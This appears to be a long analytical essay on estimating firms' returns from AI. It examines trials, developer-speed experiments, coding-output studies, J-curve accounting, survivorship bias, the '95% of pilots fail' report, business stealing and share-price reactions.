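Researchers often register their plans before a trial so that readers can see which results they set out to find. In *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the registration for this trial, revenue is a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes are the number of uses for AI, an index of progress such as having launched a product or won customers, and survival six months after the programme. The paper came out before those six months had passed. Higher sales over ten weeks are encouraging, but the survival figures will be better evidence of whether the firms became stronger.

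The registration also lists 585 enrolled ventures, 70 more than the paper analyses. Buteau puts attrition at 1.6%, balanced across the groups, but that figure appears to be based on the 515 analysed. According to *The Mapping Problem*, on the blog thinkingaides, a firm had to file at least one progress report after the baseline to enter the sample. The missing ventures don't bias the comparison if they left before the workshops diverged, but they could if disappointed founders left one group faster than the other.

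### Sales trials inside one retailer

Large companies can run much more precise experiments on their own customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports trials involving millions of users and products at a cross-border online retail platform, which added generative AI to seven parts of its business in 2023 and 2024. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much AI improved on what the platform was already doing. The gains came mainly from more visitors making a purchase, not from larger orders.

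Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* summarizes the trials, in which sales rose by about 16% with customer-service chatbots and 2% with AI-written product descriptions. These percentages apply only to the sales each trial covered, so they can't be added up into a return for the whole firm. If shoppers who use a chatbot account for a tenth of a retailer's sales, a 16% increase in those sales raises total sales by 1.6%.

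Trials that randomise products can also overstate the gain to the firm, because shoppers may buy an item with a better description instead of a similar item from the control group. The trial would then count the same switch as a gain for one product and a shortfall for the other, even though the retailer sold no more than before. Sales figures do not include the cost of the AI.

### Developers who felt faster

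Task experiments avoid much of the noise in company accounts, and the best known is from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced software developers, who worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and Imas reports that after doing the work they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

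The slowdown applies to experts using the tools of early 2025 on code they already understood, and it is no guide to what AI does for developers in late 2026. The developers' misjudgement still matters for surveys of executives, who have a harder time estimating AI's effect and no timing data to check their estimates against.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the original study. METR (2026) estimates that with AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger because some developers and tasks were missing from the data.

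### When nobody wants to be in the control group

By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Some refused to take part in the experiment. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

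An experiment can miss most of the gain from AI if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight ordinary ones, which AI shortens from 2 hours to 1.8 each. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

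The 67% could also be misleading. Without AI, the developer might never have started the 20-hour tasks, which may be worth the 2 hours they take with AI but not 20. Some of METR's participants said they had begun choosing different kinds of work because of AI. The hours saved on such tasks overstate the value of completing them.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, because the people and tasks missing from the data are those with the highest expected gains. That is plausible, but it assumes developers know roughly where AI helps them, and the results of the 2025 trial are good reason to doubt that. Developers may also refuse to give up AI because it makes the work more pleasant, whether or not it makes them faster. And METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 between the trials, which probably put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

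Measuring how long a task takes has also become harder, because developers often work on something else while an AI agent carries out a long task on its own. One recorded hour may then include work on two or three tasks.

The possible fixes all have drawbacks. Giving every developer the same tasks would stop them from holding any back, but those tasks may not resemble their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make them less likely to hold tasks back, but more people would refuse to take part and the estimate would be less precise. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

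Trials with whole firms have the same problem, because few managers would give up AI for a year to serve as a comparison. The start-up trial avoided it by giving every start-up AI and randomising only the advice on how to use it. More experiments will probably have to do something similar, so they will measure the return to using AI better, or using more of it, rather than the return to having it at all.

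### From written code to finished software

Even a perfectly measured gain on a task may not increase the firm's output. Three studies from 2026 follow software from coding towards the finished product. They use difference-in-differences or similar comparisons rather than experiments, so the doubts about that method apply to them too.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking engineering work, and compared those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one software company.

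Programmers save their work in small steps called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they submit it to colleagues for review as a pull request. A release is a finished version for users.

| | Coding activity | Closer to the finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton: AI agents | Lines of code +30%, pull requests +23% | Completed tasks: no clear change, and a rise above 12% ruled out |
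| Demirer and colleagues: all tools together | Commits +180% | Projects +50%, releases +30% |
| He and colleagues: one company | Pull requests +12% at first, about +50% with continued use | Not measured |

In Chen and Stratton's data, the gain does not extend past code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms were completing the same number of tasks only because each task had become bigger. They also found no effect on total employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%.

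They argue that the timing of adoption was close to random, because legal and security approval takes much longer at some firms than at others. That is reasonable for the delay between deciding to buy a tool and using it, but it doesn't cover the decision itself, which a firm might make just as it starts an ambitious new product. In that case, their output estimate would probably be too high, which would strengthen the conclusion that little of the coding gain turned into output. But the estimate could be too low if firms adopted AI when their projects were falling behind.

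Demirer and colleagues found an even steeper decline along the chain. With all generations of tools in use, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any.

They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. If code and human effort have equal weight (a choice made here for simplicity), that elasticity gives

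output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did more or AI took over some of their work.

Part of the decline may come from how output is measured rather than from a bottleneck. AI tends to write long code and can commit its work in many small steps, so 17 times as many lines is certainly not 17 times as much work. If each commit now represents less work than it used to, the 180% overstates the productivity gain, and less of that gain was lost before release than the model implies.

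The size of the coding gain is uncertain too. Because so many developers now use AI, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This keeps hidden AI users out of the comparison group, but other changes over the year could be mistaken for an effect of AI. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The oldest AI tools, which suggest code as the developer types, have also been tested in experiments. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these tools raised commits by 36%. In three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers, summarised by Imas, a similar assistant raised commits by about 14% and pull requests by 26%. The trials were noisy and took place inside large companies, but the lower estimate for commits suggests that some of the 36% may reflect selection bias.

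### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer set engineers an official target in June 2025, which was to double merged pull requests per person within a year with the help of AI. The company came close to the target in April 2026.

The developers who adopted AI early were already nearly two standard deviations more productive beforehand, so comparing users with non-users would have greatly overstated AI's effect. Using difference-in-differences instead, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 50% to AI. The total nearly doubled, so a further rise of roughly a third on top of the 50% came from something else, or from effects of AI that the method assigns to the general trend.

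The initial 12% is easier to believe than the full 50%, because the 50% depends on how heavily each developer used AI. A developer with a lot to build in a given month will probably use more AI and submit more pull requests, even if the AI adds nothing. He and colleagues call the evidence for an effect strong but say they can't determine its exact size, because the developers chose when and how much to use the tools. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending.

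The additional pull requests were larger than before and contained more new features and bug fixes, so people don't seem to have inflated the count, for example by splitting one change into several, even though the public target gave them a reason to. Longer working hours can explain at most a fifth of the increase.

The extra work fell on code review, as it did in Chen and Stratton's study, but the company dealt with it differently. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated systems took over much of the checking, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat. This suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, though code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause problems.

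Automated review may have let this company avoid the queue that held back the 718 firms. But a pull request is an intermediate product. Chen and Stratton also found more pull requests, but the gain faded when they counted completed tasks. He and colleagues have no equivalent measure, so their results don't show whether the company's customers received 50% more software, or paid more for it.

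## Choosing the time window and counting failures

Firms usually pay for AI before they benefit from it, so the estimated return depends on when the analyst measures it. Suppose AI changes each adopter's margin in the invented industry as follows.

| Year after adoption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on margin (points) | −3 | 0 | +2 | +3 | +3 |

The true return is 1 point, the average over all five years. A study that covers only the first year finds a loss of 3 points, and one that covers only the last two years finds a gain of 3. An investor who discounts later profits by 10% a year would put the return at about 0.7 points.

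Rapid adoption makes AI's average effect look worse because more of the adopters are new. If the number of new adopters doubles every year for five years, just over half of all adopters at the end of that period are in their first year. The average effect across adopters is then −1 point, even though every one of them is on course to gain.

Waiting longer creates a different problem. By then, some of the firms for which AI went badly may have closed and left the data.

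### Investment that the accounts miss

When measured productivity falls after adoption and then rises, economists call the pattern a J-curve. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains it as an accounting error. To use a technology as broad as AI, a firm has to redesign its work, train people and develop new products. These efforts create lasting assets, but most of those assets never appear on a balance sheet.

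Suppose an insurer with 100 employees has 10 of them spend a year reorganising claims handling around AI. The wage bill stays the same and the insurer handles 10% fewer claims, so its productivity appears to fall. It wouldn't fall if the accounts counted the new procedures and training as output. Later the insurer handles more claims with the same staff and equipment, and its productivity appears to jump. Part of that jump is the return on the earlier investment in procedures and training.

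For productivity growth, the error is

true growth − measured growth = hidden investment per measured dollar × measured investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

If a firm spends 5% of its output on AI, adds $3 of hidden investment to each measured dollar, and increases that investment by 40% a year while its capital grows by 20%, the accounts understate its productivity growth by 3 × 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 3 percentage points. The error is zero when investment and capital grow at the same rate, and the accounts overstate productivity growth when investment grows more slowly than capital.

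Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices, reasoning that investors will pay for a valuable asset even if accountants ignore it. Among listed American companies, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on the controls. An earlier study they cite found as much as $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computer equipment, with a standard error of about $4.

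In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American TFP in 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if the hidden assets tied to computers and software were counted. This estimate is not for AI, whose effects they found to be "small but growing".

### Losses that are real

McElheran and colleagues, who include Brynjolfsson, argue that the early losses in manufacturing are mostly real rather than an accounting error, because AI disrupts production and the plant produces less for a while.

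Their evidence includes a build-up of unfinished goods. Many American factories deliberately keep few of these, so a build-up suggests that the stages of production are no longer well coordinated. McElheran and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more AI use added $2.9 million to a plant's stock of unfinished goods and raised its number of industrial robots by about 50%. Structured management fell by 0.83 standard deviations more at older plants than at younger ones. Ordinary workers at the older plants took less part in reviewing performance figures, and fewer employees knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues suggest that old plants dismantled routines that had carried their workers' knowledge.

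This is a plausible account of how AI could do damage, but all of these estimates use the doubtful instrument based on missing AI expertise. The inventory estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about $0.1 million to $5.7 million. Plants that didn't complain of lacking expertise held about $240,000 more unfinished goods than plants that did, and the estimate is that difference divided by the instrument's small effect on AI use. The plants that did complain may have been better run, and so controlled their stocks better during the supply disruptions of 2021.

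Both explanations can be true, but they imply different returns. If the accounts are wrong, the firm owns something worth roughly what it spent, but if production was disrupted, later gains have to make up for the lost output. It is hard to separate the two using share prices, because the model in *The Productivity J-Curve* combines hidden assets and adjustment costs in a single number.

### What happened to early adopters by 2021

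To show a J-curve, a study must also find that performance rises after the initial dip. McElheran and colleagues compared growth from 2017 to 2021 among manufacturing firms that had used AI to different degrees in 2017. Over the four years in total, firms with one standard deviation more AI use grew 0.84% more in employment, 0.47% more in revenue and 0.34% more in revenue per worker. Young firms did better, and the estimated revenue advantage disappeared at a firm age of about 40 years.

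This upturn is too small to be a recovery. Value added had fallen by 1.9% between 2012 and 2017 for the same difference in AI use, so a gain of 0.34% in revenue per worker would make up less than a fifth of the loss. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different outcomes and controls.

The growth figures also cover only firms that were still operating in 2021. In the July 2025 version of the paper, McElheran and colleagues mentioned this condition in the abstract but not in the introduction's description of the later growth. By December they had added "conditional on survival" there and acknowledged that the estimates probably still have some upward selection bias.

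They don't report whether AI users closed more often than other firms. Their growth measure divides the change by the average of the first and last values, so a firm that closed would score −200%. If one standard deviation more AI use raised the chance of closing by just 0.4 percentage points over four years, that would cancel the gain in employment.

Survival could also bias the estimate downwards. If AI kept some weak firms open, their slow growth would pull down the average for AI users. The estimate of earlier losses also leaves out firms that closed, because it requires accounts from both 2012 and 2017. A firm that adopted AI in 2014 and closed in 2016 is missing, so the average loss may have been larger than 1.9%.

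### Telling a J-curve from a failure

A manager whose AI project loses money can call the loss an investment. That claim is testable if the manager says in advance how large the later gain should be and when it should arrive. At a 10% discount rate, a firm that gives up 3 points of margin for one year needs its margin to be 0.3 points higher in every later year to break even. If the promised date passes without a gain and the manager postpones it, the simplest explanation is that the project failed.

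If hidden investment caused the loss, the firm should have records of training, redesigned processes and staff moved off their usual work, and the loss should shrink as these activities end. The same checks could test Kikuchi's suggestion that banks' returns fell before adoption because of preparatory spending.

For listed companies, market value is another clue. In the accounting version of the J-curve, measured productivity falls while investors continue to value what the firm is building. If the project is simply failing, productivity and market value should both eventually fall. But enthusiasm for AI can hold up the firm's share price for a while even if the project is failing, so this clue is weak without evidence of the spending.

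A loss can be too large for hidden investment to be its main cause. Hidden investment could explain the 44% fall in TFP that McElheran and colleagues estimated with their instrument only if the affected plants put 44% of what they could produce into assets that the accounts miss, and few factories could do that and stay open.

The best test tracks every firm that adopted AI in the same year, including those that later stopped using it or closed. If average profitability rises only among the survivors, the rise may only reflect the weakest firms dropping out of the average.

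### The firms that closed

Suppose AI raises margins by 3 points at 80 of 100 adopters in the invented industry and lowers them by 7 points at the other 20, which then close.

(80 × 3 − 20 × 7) / 100 = 1 point

An analyst who uses only the accounts of firms that are still open will report a return of 3 points, an error called survivorship bias. Difference-in-differences doesn't remove this bias if it requires accounts from before and after adoption for every firm, because the calculation then leaves out the 20 closed firms. Using an instrument or a lottery doesn't add those firms to the data either.

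The best remedy is to start with a list of every firm that adopted AI and look for the last accounts, tax records or bankruptcy filings of those that closed. The analyst also has to decide how to count a firm after it closes. It no longer has a profit margin, and recording its profit as zero from then on would leave out the money its owners lost.

If those records don't exist, the analyst can still work out a range. In this example,

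average effect = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × effect at the missing firms

If AI changed the missing firms' margins by between −10 and +10 points, the average effect is between 0.4 and 4.4 points. It is zero only if AI lowered their margins by 12 points on average. Readers can judge whether a loss that large is likely.

These bounds require the analyst to know how many adopters are missing and to set a believable limit on what happened to them. Margins have no natural lower limit, since a firm with almost no revenue can have a margin of −500%. The bounds also depend on the 3 points being a sound estimate for the survivors, so they don't remove the bias that arises if strong firms were more likely to adopt.

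A randomised trial allows a narrower range. Suppose 100 firms are offered AI and another 100 are not. After two years, 80 of the firms with the offer are still open, and their average margin is 11%. Of the firms without the offer, 90 are still open, and their average margin is 8%. Those 90 include 10 that would have closed if they had received the offer, but nobody knows which.

| The 10 firms that would have closed | Average margin of the other 80 | Estimated gain |
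|---|---|---|
| The weakest, averaging 0% | 9% | 2 points |
| The strongest, averaging 16% | 7% | 4 points |

The gain is therefore between 2 and 4 points, provided the offer never saved a firm that would otherwise have closed. But this range applies only to firms that would survive either way. It leaves out the losses of firms that AI put out of business, so it isn't an investor's expected return from funding adopters.

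### Abandoned projects, case studies and listed companies

Survivorship bias also occurs inside a firm that stays open. Suppose a company runs ten AI pilots at $100,000 each, abandons seven and earns $300,000 from each of the other three. Those three each earned three times their cost, but the company spent $1 million in total to earn $900,000. A budget request based only on the three successes would leave out the $700,000 spent on the other seven.

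Counting unfinished projects as failures makes AI look worse than it is. According to *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), a report by the consultancy ISG, 31% of the AI uses that companies had prioritised were in full production in 2025, double the share a year earlier. Some projects that looked stuck in 2024 may just have been slow. But a project can reach production without making money, and a list of priorities may leave out ideas that companies dropped early. The same caution applies to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), in which the share of respondents who said AI was scaling across their organisation rose from 38% to 44% in a year.

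Case studies are even more selective, since companies rarely publicise their failures. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) describes a database of more than 130 corporate case studies with explicit gains from AI. The drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, reported that an AI tool cut the time needed to write certain documents from weeks to minutes. Raynovich acknowledges that the database is meant to capture successes rather than failures, but still concludes that a 95% failure rate is impossible. That doesn't follow, because 130 successes would be a 5% success rate if companies had made 2,600 attempts.

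Case studies can show how AI helps a particular business, but estimating the average return also requires knowing how many attempts were made. Vendors' customer counts have a similar gap. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that more than 1 million business customers use the company's tools, but that figure excludes customers who tried them and left.

Samples of listed companies leave out firms that failed before they could sell shares to the public. This affects share-price estimates of hidden assets, because start-ups whose training and new processes turned out to be worthless never had a share price. Starting from a current list makes the problem worse. An analyst who studies the past ten years of today's S&P 500 members has picked companies partly for having done well. But some of the most successful adopters may also disappear from the stock market because a larger company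 buys them, and leaving those out lowers the estimate.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Fortune (2025) reported in August that only about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots achieved rapid revenue growth. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technology for AI agents. The report's summary makes a different claim, that "95% of organizations are getting zero return".

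The research combined interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. The 95% comes from a chart with these figures.

| Share of organisations | General chatbots | Custom or built-in AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
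| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Only the last column gives the 95% failure rate, because it counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. In a video for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin points out that 20% of organisations ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, so the success rate among those that ran one is 25%. Challapally and colleagues divide implementations by pilots in the same way for chatbots and get about 83%. Raynovich adds that the chart doesn't make clear which group each percentage refers to, so even the 25% is uncertain.

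Wiblin also estimates that the 5% represents two or three of the 52 organisations. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 16% when based on all 52, and about 7% to 65% when based only on the ten or so that ran pilots. Both intervals treat the organisations as a random sample, which they probably weren't.

A custom tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Nobody had to check the accounts, and a modest gain could count as failure. Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, quoted by Raynovich, notes that "unsuccessful" therefore doesn't mean zero return. Elsewhere, the report uses two other standards, describing the 5% as tools that "reached production" or as pilots "extracting millions in value".

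The time window was also short. The research ran from January to June 2025, and Marketing AI Institute quotes a definition of success that included measuring the return six months after the pilot. But Challapally and colleagues found that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are*, quotes their warning that six months may be too short and understate success.

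However, Penn goes too far in treating the 5% as projects that companies completed within six months, which he considers remarkably fast. The chart shows how far organisations had got, and some may have started long before 2025. Wiblin also overstates the case when he says that a quarter of custom AI applications rapidly turned a profit. The chart counts organisations rather than applications, and an organisation could qualify on the basis of a remark about productivity.

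People on both sides had commercial interests. According to Wiblin, all four people behind the report were working on AI agents, the technology it recommends. Raynovich's firm sells access to its database of successes, and Penn's firm advises companies on AI.

The report doesn't compare AI with other technology either. Goedecke cites studies that found failure rates of 84% for large IT overhauls and 61% for IT projects in general. Definitions of failure vary too much to rank these figures against the 95%, but the figures suggest that high failure rates aren't peculiar to AI.

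Even an accurate failure rate can't measure the return to AI, because it doesn't show how the same companies would have done without AI. A company that saw no improvement might have lost customers without its AI tool, and one that credited AI with a large gain might have grown anyway. The report's advice to buy AI tools rather than build them has the same weakness. Bought tools reached deployment about 67% of the time and internally built ones about 33%, but Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the companies that bought may have differed in other ways. Those rates are also hard to reconcile with the 25%, unless "deployment" was an easier standard to meet than success.

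A failure rate also leaves out how much the successful firms gain and how much the others lose. If 5% of adopters gained 20 points of margin and the other 95% gained nothing, the average return would be 1 point. In the example with 20 closures, 80% of adopters succeeded and the average return was also 1 point.

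## Getting from productivity to profit and from one firm to its market

A firm can become more productive with AI without making more profit. Competition may force it to pass the savings on to customers, its workers may win higher pay, its AI supplier may charge enough to take part of the gain, and the cost of reorganising may use up the rest.

### Who keeps a 5% cost saving

Suppose a firm sells a million units a year at $100 each. Each unit costs $92 to make, leaving a profit of $8. AI then cuts the unit cost by 5%, to $87.40, saving $4.60. Assume that all firms in the market start out alike, that each keeps selling the same number of units, and that competition lowers the price by the average saving across the market.

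| Share of the market using AI | Price | Profit per unit with AI | Profit per unit without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $100.00 | $12.60 | $8.00 |
| Half | $97.70 | $10.30 | $5.70 |
| Almost all | $95.40 | $8.00 | $3.40 |

If only one firm adopts AI, its profit rises by more than half. Once almost all of its rivals have adopted it too, the firm earns $8 again and customers get the whole saving. But giving up AI would now reduce its earnings to $3.40.

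The return from adopting AI therefore depends on what it is compared with. If a manager adopts while rivals carry on as they are, the firm gains $4.60 per unit in every row. An investor who owns shares in the whole industry would compare adopters' profits with those in a world without AI, where every firm earns $8. By that comparison, adopters gain $4.60, $2.30 or nothing, depending on the row.

Customers don't always get the full saving. Prices fall less when a few firms dominate the market. Lower prices can also attract new customers, and selling 10% more units at $8 each would raise total profit by 10%.

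Falling prices can hide the productivity gain too. If every firm adopts, each makes the same output with 5% less input, so true productivity rises by 5.3%. But the price falls by 4.6%, so revenue per unit of input rises by only 0.4%. An analyst who measures output in dollars and doesn't adjust for the lower price would miss nearly all the gain.

Even if only one firm adopts AI, it may not keep the $4.60. If pay makes up $46 of its unit cost, a 10% pay rise takes the whole $4.60. An AI supplier without competitors could charge almost as much. And if reorganising the firm costs $9.2 million, the firm needs two years to earn that back. If rivals catch up after one year and the price falls to $95.40, it will have earned back only half.

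### The few studies that measure profit

Most studies of AI in firms measure sales, productivity or jobs. Very few measure profit, and their results don't agree.

| Study | Measure | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: large American companies | Net profit margin | +5 points in technology, +12.6 points elsewhere (from 19 firms) |
| McElheran and colleagues: factories in 2021 | Profit in dollars | No clear difference, or a loss of about $11 million per plant with the instrument |
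| McElheran and colleagues: manufacturers, 2012–2017 | Profit, compared with each firm's own past | A fall |
| Kikuchi: American banks | Return on equity | +0.42 or −4.28 points, depending on the method |
| Otis and colleagues: Kenyan small businesses | Index of revenue and profit | No clear average effect |

Only the Kenyan trial assigned AI at random, and it tested one chatbot adviser at very small businesses. The other estimates have the weaknesses described earlier.

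Some measures of profit leave out part of what a firm spends on AI. McElheran and colleagues subtract wages, materials, energy and purchased services from a plant's sales, but not the cost of its equipment. A plant that rents AI software would therefore look less profitable than one that buys servers for the same purpose, even if both spend the same amount.

Costs can give indirect evidence about profit. Acharya and colleagues found no significant change in adopters' operating costs as a share of sales, and concluded that AI works mainly by helping firms innovate rather than by cutting their costs. But one year after adoption, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in costs of about 29 cents per dollar of sales to a rise of about 56 cents, so a large gain or loss in profit margin could easily go undetected.

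### When an adopter's gain is a rival's loss

Difference-in-differences assumes that AI leaves the comparison firms alone. This fails when adopters take customers from them, which economists call business stealing.

Suppose AI saves no costs in the invented industry but helps the 400 adopters win customers from the other 600 firms. The adopters gain 0.6 points of margin and the others lose 0.4 points, with both measured as a share of revenue before AI. The total gain equals the total loss, since 400 × 0.6 = 600 × 0.4. The usual calculation gives

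0.6 − (−0.4) = 1 point

which is the same answer as when AI really does save each adopter 1 point.

| | Adopters | Other firms | Estimated return | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves costs | +1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| AI moves customers | +0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| AI does both | +1.6 | −0.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

In the last row, the estimate of the adopters' return includes the rivals' loss. An analyst who applied the 2 points to 40% of the industry would expect average margins to rise by 0.8 points, twice the actual rise.

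Closer matching can make this worse, because the firm most like an adopter is often its closest competitor. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem if the firms with and without AI sell to the same customers. A better experiment would offer AI to all the firms in some towns and none in others, then compare total profits between towns.

AI can also help firms that don't use it, for example when they copy a product that a rival designed with AI. The comparison firms then do better than they would have without AI, so the estimated return is too low.

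### From adopters to the whole economy

Acharya and colleagues allow for effects on non-adopters when they estimate how AI has changed American productivity. Their main estimates are that AI raised TFP by 8.87% among adopters and lowered it by 0.7% among non-adopters, for a net gain of 0.61% across the economy.

The 8.87% is the adopters' gain *relative to* non-adopters, so it already includes the non-adopters' loss. In logarithms, the relative gain is 0.085 and the non-adopters' change is −0.007, so the adopters' own gain is 0.078, or about 8.1%. Acharya and colleagues then weight each group by its share of American GDP in 2015, which was 8.72% for adopters and 9.89% for non-adopters:

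0.0872 × 0.078 + 0.0989 × (−0.007) = 0.0061

If they had ignored the effect on non-adopters, the answer would have been 0.74%, about a fifth higher.

The way TFP is measured casts doubt on the 0.7% loss. The calculation first subtracts the industry average for that year from each firm's output and inputs. Suppose 2 of an industry's 10 firms adopt AI and become 8.5% more productive, while nothing changes at the other 8. The industry average rises by 1.7%, so each of the 8 appears to become 1.7% less productive. This method would therefore produce a small apparent loss among non-adopters even if adopters had no effect on them.

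The total also assumes no change in the other 81% of the economy, which includes private companies, banks and firms without patents. If those businesses also lost 0.7%, for example because they compete with the adopters, the economy's gain would fall from 0.61% to about 0.04%.

The 0.61% is an average of how far productivity was above its old level one, two and three years after adoption. Adopters' relative gains in those years were 0.082, 0.080 and 0.093, so nearly all of the rise came in the first year. Acharya and colleagues describe the 0.61% as a contribution to growth in a representative year after adoption, which makes it easy to misread as yearly growth. Adding it for each of the three years would count the same gain three times.

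All of this depends on the 8.87% being an effect of AI. The researchers report that the result holds when they use an instrument, but the same instrument failed for patents.

### Did the market grow?

Another way to detect business stealing is to study total sales across a whole market, which rise when a firm makes a new sale but not when it takes one from a competitor.

Barwick and colleagues did this for the Chinese shopping platform where adopters' sales rose by about half. They compared product categories by how hard it was for buyers and sellers to find a good match before the AI tools arrived. The tools should help most where matching was hardest, because adopters post more detailed product information. In those categories, existing sellers' sales grew more, and more new sellers and products appeared. They conclude from this pattern that AI expanded total sales.

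This is better evidence against pure business stealing than any comparison of individual sellers. But customers who spend more on one category may spend less on another, or buy less from other platforms and ordinary shops. The difficult categories may also have grown for another reason, such as an improvement to the platform's search engine.

The size of a category's growth matters as well as its direction. If adopters make 20% of a category's sales and increase their sales by 50%, the category should grow by 10% when no other seller loses sales. Growth of only 4% would mean that adopters took more than half of their gain from other sellers, even though the category grew.

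More sales don't guarantee more profit for the sellers, especially when new sellers are entering. If the AI tools make it easier to open a shop, competition may lower prices until customers and the platform get most of the gain.

Spillovers can also occur between plants owned by the same company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that labour productivity was 40% higher at plants that did not adopt AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere. For example, one plant might benefit from a sister plant's better forecasts. Comparing the two plants would then make AI look worse than it is for the firm. If AI lowers productivity by 2% at the plant that adopts it and raises it by 2% at an equally large sister plant, the comparison shows a loss of 4%, even though the firm's overall productivity is unchanged.

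The 40% is hard to believe as a typical effect, because it depends on the same doubtful instrument as the 44% loss. Business stealing within the firm may also be a simpler explanation than shared knowledge. A company struggling to install AI at one factory may send urgent orders to another, which then looks more productive because its machines are busier.

### What share prices measure

Share prices react to AI long before its effects appear in company accounts. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) compared American companies by how much of their employees' work is suited to generative AI. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, shares in the fifth of companies with the most such work gained 5% relative to shares in the fifth with the least.

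To measure exposure, the researchers had a language model score 19,265 work tasks. A task scored 1 if a chatbot could already halve the time it took without lowering quality, 0.5 if the chatbot would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. They averaged the scores for each occupation, then weighted the occupations by their share of each company's staff. In slides from spring 2025, Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025) put IBM at 0.49 and Starbucks at 0.12.

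The staffing data are from March 2022, so adopting AI at a good moment, as the parcel carrier did, couldn't make a company more exposed. But exposure measures how much a company *could* use AI, not whether it does.

A share's price depends on all the profits that investors expect, discounted for waiting and risk. A 5% rise in the value of a $100 million company adds $5 million. If investors discount future profits by 6% a year, that rise could mean that they expect an extra $300,000 a year forever, or that they see a one-in-ten chance of an extra $3 million a year. No company could have earned much from ChatGPT within two weeks, so the rise must reflect profits that investors expected, possibly wrongly.

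The 5% is also a relative gain. If exposed companies had lost 1% and the others 6%, the difference would still be 5 percentage points. In the paper's first version, from May 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported that financial companies as a group lost value after ChatGPT's release, but the more exposed ones did better than the less exposed. In property and rental businesses, the more exposed companies did worse. The researchers suggest that new competitors might displace some existing firms. If investors expected exposed companies to take business from the others, the 5% would include both the exposed companies' gains and the others' losses, as a difference-in-differences estimate would.

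News about American inflation and interest rates also came out during those two weeks, and such news affects some industries more than others. Comparing companies only within the same industry reduces this problem. The gap then falls from about 0.4% a day to between 0.2% and 0.3%, depending on how the researchers define an industry.

### Did the expected profits arrive?

Investors seem to have expected some companies to keep their savings from AI rather than lose them to competition. The 2025 slides report larger share-price gains from exposure to AI at companies with more useful data of their own, and no clear gain at companies with little. A customer-service chatbot trained on a company's own records is harder for rivals to copy than a subscription anyone can buy, so the company should keep more of the benefit.

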